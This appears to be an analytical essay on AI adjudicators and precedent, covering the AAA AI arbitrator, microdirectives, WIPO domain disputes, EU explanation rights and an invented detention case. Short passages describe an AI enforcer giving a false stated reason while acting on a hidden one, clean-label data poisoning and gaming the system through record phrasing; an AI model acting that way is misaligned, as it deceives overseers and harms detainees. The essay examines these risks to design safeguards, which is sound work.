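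In Caputo's comparison, Constitutional AI resembles Dworkin's approach and case repositories resemble Sunstein's, and each technique shares the weakness of the approach it resembles. Under Constitutional AI, a developer who tells a model to be "just" leaves its training data to determine what that means, and nobody can be sure what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Cases are more specific, but any two are alike in countless ways, so a model needs a way to tell which similarities matter. Feng and colleagues had experts choose the relevant facts, but Caputo objects that this leaves out anyone who disagrees with the experts about what matters.

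Caputo recommends combining the two. Members of the public would choose principles, and a model would generate sample cases under them for people to decide. Their decisions would give the principles a more definite meaning. If people who had chosen different principles agreed on a case, that case could serve as a fixed point for later ones. Some principles, such as protection for minorities, would outrank others when they conflicted. Caputo wrote most of the essay in 2024 and says that experiments are needed to test whether any of this works.

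The proposal is sensible, since courts also use cases to fill in vague words. The essay is less convincing in its broader claim that training data is a form of precedent. Caputo's reason is that a model extends patterns from past text much as a judge extends past decisions. But Schauer distinguishes precedent from experience, and a model that has learned from millions of documents is more like the cook who knows from experience how long to boil an egg. None of those documents has authority over the model, and a departure from one doesn't have to be explained.

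### Drafting real awards

The systems described so far were tested on disputes or conversations that were already over. One that works on live disputes opened in November 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association is a private organisation that administers arbitrations. Its AI arbitrator handles construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. The process has four steps, as set out in the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*:

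1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. They confirm that the AI has summarised their submissions accurately.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

The second step gives each party a chance to notice a missing fact before it affects the result.

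Past cases enter the system through training. The law firm Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* reports that the association trained it on a large body of earlier construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Training blends the influence of many awards, so a losing party cannot identify one that decided the case and argue that its own case is different. The citations in the draft refer to the parties' own evidence. Commercial arbitration is also normally private, and one award does not bind the next arbitrator, so another builder with the same problem usually can't read or rely on the reasons given to the losing builder.

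The American Arbitration Association (2025) estimates that the system cuts costs by at least 35 percent and time by 20 to 25 percent in these cases. Those figures do not measure whether similar disputes get similar awards, or how often the human arbitrator changes the draft. Liu's experiments with Chinese judges suggest that the frequency of changes matters, because delegating the writing reinforced the judges' bias. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, which covers the annulment of an arbitral award in Canada, notes that too much reliance on AI is hard to detect when an award contains no obvious errors, such as invented cases.

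### Which features of precedent do they have?

| System | Source of past decisions | Reasons it keeps | Force in later cases | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case repositories | Public ratings of real and invented questions | Facts that experts thought relevant | Guidance | People edit and rate cases |
| Case law grounding | Communities' past decisions | None | Binding once the decider accepts that a case applies | No procedure |
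| CyberJurors | Verdicts of human juries | Guidelines that a model wrote | Guidance | New guidelines join the old |
| Rewritten principles | None | None | The new wording applies to every case | Developers rewrite the rule |
| AI arbitrator | Earlier awards, through training | Reasons in each award | Not binding | The human arbitrator can revise each draft |

In the tests of case law grounding and CyberJurors, every precedent came from people, so a model's mistake in one case never became a precedent for later ones. An AI enforcer that followed its own decisions could repeat a mistake thousands of times, and neither test measured how often that would happen.

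The stored cases also lack most of what a lawyer would use to distinguish them. Case law grounding finds similar texts, but texts can be similar in ways that have nothing to do with the outcome. Its records contain no reasons, so Horty's reason model could not be applied to them. CyberJurors keeps guidelines, but a model composes each set from the views of 17 people, and perhaps none of those people would have endorsed the result. Lawyers face a milder version of this problem when British judges write separate opinions in the same case.

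None of the systems that store cases has anything like an appeal in which a losing party could ask for a bad precedent to be overruled. The closest equivalent is in *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a society where language models act as citizens, judges and lawmakers. At set intervals the simulated legislature reviews lawsuits, especially those that no existing law covers, and can add, change or remove rules. A citizen who loses a lawsuit can prompt a change in the law, but the judges cannot make that change because they may only apply existing rules.

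## What would make an AI enforcer's precedents checkable and contestable?

Nobody has built an AI enforcer whose rulings become precedents that the losing party can challenge. Most of the parts exist separately in courts, formal models and research prototypes, and an invented case can show how they might fit together. None of the people who developed the parts has proposed this combined design.

### A weekend in a cell

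Suppose Marlow's constitution also promises "prompt" review by a judge to anyone whom the police arrest without a warrant. An AI enforcer checks each detention and can order the police to bring the person before a judge at once. At 10 p.m. on a Friday, the police arrest a man named Finch on suspicion of burglary. By noon on Sunday, 38 hours later, no judge has reviewed the arrest. The police explain that Finch needs an interpreter and that none is free until Monday. The case then goes through eight steps:

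1. The enforcer summarises the custody record and asks both sides to confirm the summary, as the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator does. Finch's lawyer, who has forty other clients that weekend, confirms it without speaking to him.
2. The enforcer describes the case with factors from a published list, as in Horty's models. Two favour Finch: he has waited more than 24 hours, and the police have finished their paperwork. Two favour the police: no interpreter is available, and the courts are closed for the weekend. Lawyers, police officers and former detainees drew up the list, much as legal experts chose the relevant facts for Feng and colleagues' case repository.
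3. The enforcer rules for the police and gives one reason, the lack of an interpreter. Under a rule borrowed from *Chenery*, the police cannot later defend the order on any other ground.
4. A separate program compares the order with earlier ones. Di Florio and colleagues developed their logic as a basis for tools of this kind, which would verify a machine-learning system's legal predictions. In Order 212, the police had finished their paperwork and were only waiting for the courts to reopen, and the detainee won because the paperwork was finished. In Order 340, the police won because no interpreter was available, but they had not finished the paperwork. Neither order settles Finch's case, so the ruling passes. It also survives a rerun with a different name and neighbourhood, a test that comes from the war crimes experiments.
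5. At 12:04 the enforcer publishes the order without Finch's name. The order lists the factors, the reason, the earlier orders and the version of the model. It also states what would have changed the result, an idea from a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice: if an interpreter had been available, Finch would have won.
6. The lawyer sends the order to Finch's sister, who notices that last sentence. Finch speaks good English, and an officer interviewed him in English for forty minutes on Saturday. The lawyer challenges that one factor and points to the recording.
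7. A duty judge listens to the recording and removes the factor. Order 212 now requires a ruling for Finch, and she reviews his arrest herself at 6 p.m. The model for this step is French law, under which an official who hears an appeal against an algorithm's decision may not rely on the algorithm alone.
8. The original order stays public, with a note that a judge reversed it, and loses its force as a precedent. The enforcer had already relied on it in three other detentions, which the program finds and reopens. The judge's ruling enters the case base: the police cannot rely on the lack of an interpreter if they have already questioned the detainee without one.

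A small rule now applies to the word "prompt," and anyone can look up where it came from. Outsiders could fully check some of the steps but barely check others.

| Step | What an outsider can check | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether both sides confirmed the summary | That the custody record is complete |
| Factors | Whether each one is on the list and cites evidence | That the list includes everything that ought to matter |
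| Reason | Whether it uses only the recorded factors | That it influenced the result |
| Consistency | The whole comparison, by running the same program | That earlier orders recorded their facts correctly |
| Publication | Gaps in the numbering of the orders | That the operator removed only private details |
| Challenge | How many people challenge an order and how many win | That the others had a real chance to do so |
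| Review by people | The judge's written reasons | That the judge examined the evidence |
| Entry or correction | Who changed the case base, when and why | That nobody changed the enforcer's instructions instead |

The consistency test is the only step that outsiders can repeat in full, and a wrong order passed it. Finch won because someone who knew him read the order and because a recording existed.

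### Commands in advance

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett have proposed a different way to apply vague laws by machine, the *microdirective*. Lawmakers state only a general objective, and an algorithm turns it into a specific command for one person, delivered when that person needs it. In *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (2019), they compare a standard to a yield sign and a rule to a stop sign. A smart traffic light, which adjusts its signals to the traffic, is an early microdirective.

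In Marlow, a machine might have told the custody sergeant on Friday night to bring Finch before a judge by 2 p.m. on Saturday. Finch would then have waited 16 hours instead of 44, which is a serious advantage. Casey and Niblett also point out that a judge who decides afterwards may be inconsistent or influenced by hindsight.

They stress that somebody has to state the objective precisely. An algorithm that only minimised road accidents would set every speed limit at zero, so lawmakers must also give weights to travel time, fuel and pollution. Likewise, an algorithm that only minimised time in custody would release everyone immediately. Marlow's legislature would have to decide how many hours of an innocent person's detention it would accept to prevent one burglar's escape. Voters might benefit from seeing that figure, but constitution writers can often agree on a word like "prompt" when they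 could not agree on a number.

Microdirectives also produce nothing that works like a precedent. If the machine gives the police until 2 p.m. for Finch and until 9 p.m. for a second man, the second man cannot use Finch's case to argue for an earlier deadline. The difference may come from patterns in thousands of records, with no stated reason that he could dispute.

Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, argue that personalised commands would replace law with "technological management". They hold that the rule of law depends on the state treating people as able to run their own lives, and on officials being able to show that they acted for reasons. A general rule helps officials show this, because they can point to something other than their own say-so. Endicott and Yeung admit that general rules are partly arbitrary too, since their lines could just as well be drawn elsewhere.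 They would allow personalised commands in areas of government that don't need general rules.

*Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Guenther, 2026) questions the ideal behind such proposals, that AI could perfect legal norms until each one gives a single correct answer in every situation. Traffic lights come close enough to this ideal because few drivers want to argue with a red light, but somebody in a cell has much more reason to argue. As a compromise, the enforcer could send the sergeant a deadline on Friday night with the precedents that support it, and Finch or the police could challenge it like any other order.

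### Six thousand disputes a year

Disputes over internet domain names show how people can keep a large body of decisions fairly consistent without binding precedent. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, adopted the procedure in 1999. A trademark owner who wants to take over somebody's domain name must prove three things:

- The name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark.
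- The person who registered it has no right to it or legitimate interest in it.
- That person registered it, and is using it, in bad faith.

One or three panellists decide from the documents and can cancel the registration or transfer it to the trademark owner. They must give written reasons, and the decisions appear online in full except in rare cases. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, has recently received more than 6,000 complaints a year.

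"Bad faith" is a standard, and panels began to make it more specific almost immediately. In one of the first cases, in 2000, somebody had registered telstra.org, which matched the name of a large Australian phone company, and never used it. The panellist held that not using the name could still count as use in bad faith. He relied on the fame of the trademark, the registrant's efforts to hide their identity, and the lack of any plausible honest use for the name. Later panels turned factors like these into a standard list.

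No panel has to follow another, but panels usually try to be consistent so that people can predict results. WIPO helps by publishing a digest of how panels generally decide recurring questions, with editions in 2005, 2011 and 2017. The digest could report both sides when panels disagreed, as early editions did on whether a critic may use a company's trademark, with nothing added, as the address of a website criticising the company. By 2017 most panels thought this too likely to mislead visitors, although the digest noted that some had allowed it in disputes between Americans.

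A digest like this would let Marlow's lawyers learn the main points without reading every order. Panels can also stop following a bad decision without waiting for a higher body to overrule it. The procedure has weaknesses that would be more serious for someone in custody. The trademark owner chooses which organisation handles the dispute, so the organisations have a financial reason to please trademark owners. Many registrants never respond. There is no internal appeal, although a registrant who sues within ten business days can stop the transfer while a court considers the case.

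### What the law requires

European law gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit standing too weak. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court held that the firm had not provided it, and another court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the firm had to do.

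According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a court or supervisory authority, which will decide how much the customer may see. National law cannot give trade secrets a blanket exemption.

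This ruling would help someone challenge a single decision, but it does not require the firm to publish its reasons or treat the next customer the same way. It also would not directly cover Finch, because a separate EU directive governs personal data in police work.

The EU's AI Act adds a right that can apply even when a person takes the final decision. *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including some by police and courts. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme,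 argues that these conditions and the overlap with the GDPR may limit the right's practical impact.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union. The amended *Article 113* postpones the main duties for systems on the high-risk list until 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps its original date. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, warns readers not to assume that every deadline has moved. The rules that classify systems as high-risk have moved, however. A company could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk yet, and that the right has no practical effect until late 2027.

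France has a stricter limit. In 2018 its Constitutional Council upheld a law that let officials make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, on several conditions. Officials must be able to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in their case. They may not rely solely on an algorithm whose principles they must keep secret, or on one that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

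The decision concerned public administration, not courts, but the last condition could be a problem for any enforcer that follows its own rulings. If each order automatically became a precedent, the enforcer would be changing the rules it applied to the next person. It would probably meet the condition only if an official approved each new precedent.

### Facts and reasons

The duty judge could correct the mistake in Finch's case because it concerned a single factor that somebody could disprove. Critics of formal models would say that most of the discretion lies in recording the factors. "No interpreter is available" hides several judgments, such as how well the detainee speaks English and how hard the police looked for help. Here the police also write the record that the enforcer reads.

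Recorded factors at least make patterns visible. If one police station reports a lack of interpreters in 30 percent of its weekend detentions and a similar station nearby reports it in 4 percent, a lawyer or journalist can ask why. Such a comparison is much harder when human judges describe the facts in their own words.

The stated reason may also be false, since models' explanations often omit what influenced their outputs. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, thinks people should evaluate an AI judge by its results rather than its inner process, and he insists on written opinions. He proposes that expert evaluators read opinions by the program and by average human judges without knowing which is which. He would consider the program good enough if its opinions were at least as persuasive as the average judge's. He would also let a program decide cases itself once judges had consistently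 adopted its drafts.

Persuasiveness is a poor test for this problem, since GPT-4o kept citing precedent in the war crimes case after precedent had stopped affecting the results. Judges may also adopt a draft because they are busy. Rerunning cases with altered details, as in Finch's case, is a better test.

It also helps if a separate program holds the enforcer to its stated reasons. If the enforcer ruled against Finch because of his neighbourhood but wrote that no interpreter was available, it would still have to rule the same way in a matching case from a richer neighbourhood. The hidden motive could then affect only cases that the precedents leave open, although there would be many of these in the early years.

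### One judge in every police station

Replacing the model could change the judge in every case at once, whereas when a human judge retires, the remaining colleagues know how the court has decided similar cases. Marlow could keep using one version of the model and, before replacing it, run the new version on every stored case. If 150 of 10,000 results changed, a court would have to examine each change and decide whether to accept it as an overruling. The French condition on self-revising algorithms supports a similar approach.

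Two models that agree on 10,000 old cases may still disagree on a new kind of case. Marlow could also lose the old version if the company that owned it stopped offering it. An enforcer would therefore need a model that the state could keep and run itself.

The enforcer would also issue more orders than any lawyer could read, at 2,000 a day or 730,000 a year. Most would not matter as precedents. In the reason model, an order adds nothing new if earlier cases already required its result and it repeats their reason. If one order in 200 decided something new, there would be 3,650 such orders a year, fewer than the number of complaints WIPO receives. The routine orders still matter to the people in the cells, so judges would have to check a random sample. Checking 1,000 orders would let them estimate an error rate of around 2 percent to within about one percentage point.

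A single model also repeats its mistakes everywhere. The 21 bail magistrates in Harris County had different habits, so someone unlucky with one might have done better with another. If Marlow's enforcer wrongly held one person in 500, it would wrongly hold four people a day, and no neighbouring judge would decide differently and draw attention to the problem. A second model from another developer could decide a sample of the same cases, and people could examine where the two disagreed. In a study by He and colleagues, five models often disagreed about vague principles, so this check should catch some errors, but it would miss any that both models had learned from similar training data.

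Repeated errors are easier to correct than scattered ones, at least if the state is willing. Marlow's program could find everyone who had lost for the same bad reason, as it did for the three detainees after Finch, but it could not restore the time they had spent in detention.

### Who steers the law?

Frequent litigants would try to shape the precedents. Dutz and colleagues compare strategic litigation to a "clean-label" attack on a machine-learning system, in which an attacker adds correctly labelled examples to the training data to cause a mistake elsewhere. Because every label is correct, checking the examples one by one does not expose the attack. In Marlow, whenever the police expected to lose, they could release people just before the enforcer ruled, and the case base would fill with police victories.

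The enforcer could prevent this tactic by ruling on every detention, including those that had already ended. It would then depend less than ordinary courts on which cases people chose to bring. The police might still learn that certain phrases in a custody record tended to produce the factors they wanted. Volokh counts hacking and the exploitation of unexpected glitches among the most important practical concerns about AI judges. Rerunning a sample of cases with the record reworded would reveal some of these phrases.

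Early mistakes could become entrenched quickly, because this enforcer would reach its hundredth case in little more than an hour. One answer is to delay when an order becomes binding. Caputo mentions that the civil-law doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, which gives weight to a series of similar decisions, might be interesting to explore for AI. A series of human decisions carries weight partly because different judges reached them, whereas 500 identical orders from one model are closer to one opinion repeated 500 times. Marlow should therefore count only orders that a judge has reviewed, although this would leave the law unsettled for longer.

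Whoever can overrule precedents controls the right, and precedents could be overruled without an announcement in several ways. If the ministry that runs the police also maintained the list of factors, it could delete "the police have finished their paperwork". Order 212 would then lose its basis and Finch would lose his case, although nobody had openly overruled the order. Adding a few words to the enforcer's instructions could have a similar effect, as could a new edition of a digest if the enforcer treated the digest as law.

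The best protection is to treat all such changes as overrulings. A court independent of the police and the system's operator would have to approve each change and publish its reasons. Whoever appoints that court would have a great deal of power, but the same is true of human courts.

### A pull towards standardisation

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, worry that AI adjudication will change what people want from courts. They contrast "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice", which favours standard treatment. Machines can make codified justice cheap and at least apparently impartial. People who get used to it may value consistency more and mercy less. Re and Solow-Niederman also fear that the legal system will become harder to understand, rely too heavily on data, and leave people alienated and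 disillusioned.

*The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) describes how this could happen to a single standard. In negligence cases, courts compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonably prudent person would have done. People who want to automate the test will be tempted to read "reasonable" as "average", because an average is easier to compute. If Marlow's enforcer treated a "prompt" review as one no later than average, the police could weaken the right by slowing down everywhere.

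Sheppard expects better technology to make richer readings practical again, and today's language models can already discuss unusual circumstances at length. But he thinks replacing jurors with a machine would always have another drawback, because ordinary people would lose a way to take part in government. Californians took part in another way in 2020, when they voted down a law that would have replaced cash bail with a system relying partly on algorithmic risk scores.

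The design in Finch's case adds to the pull, because it reduces each person's situation to a list of factors marked present or absent. Re and Solow-Niederman consider several responses, including a division of labour between people and machines, and think the most promising is for government to do more to shape the market for such systems. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, compares the division of labour to video refereeing in football, where the video generally settles whether a goal was scored but the referee keeps the final say on penalties and sendings-off.

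Marlow could similarly let the enforcer decide cases that the precedents settle and send the rest to judges. At a rate of one order in 200, judges would get about ten cases a day. Finch would have seen a judge soon after noon, because neither earlier order settled his case. A detainee with the same false entry about an interpreter but unfinished paperwork would have stayed in his cell, because Order 340 would have settled his case against him.
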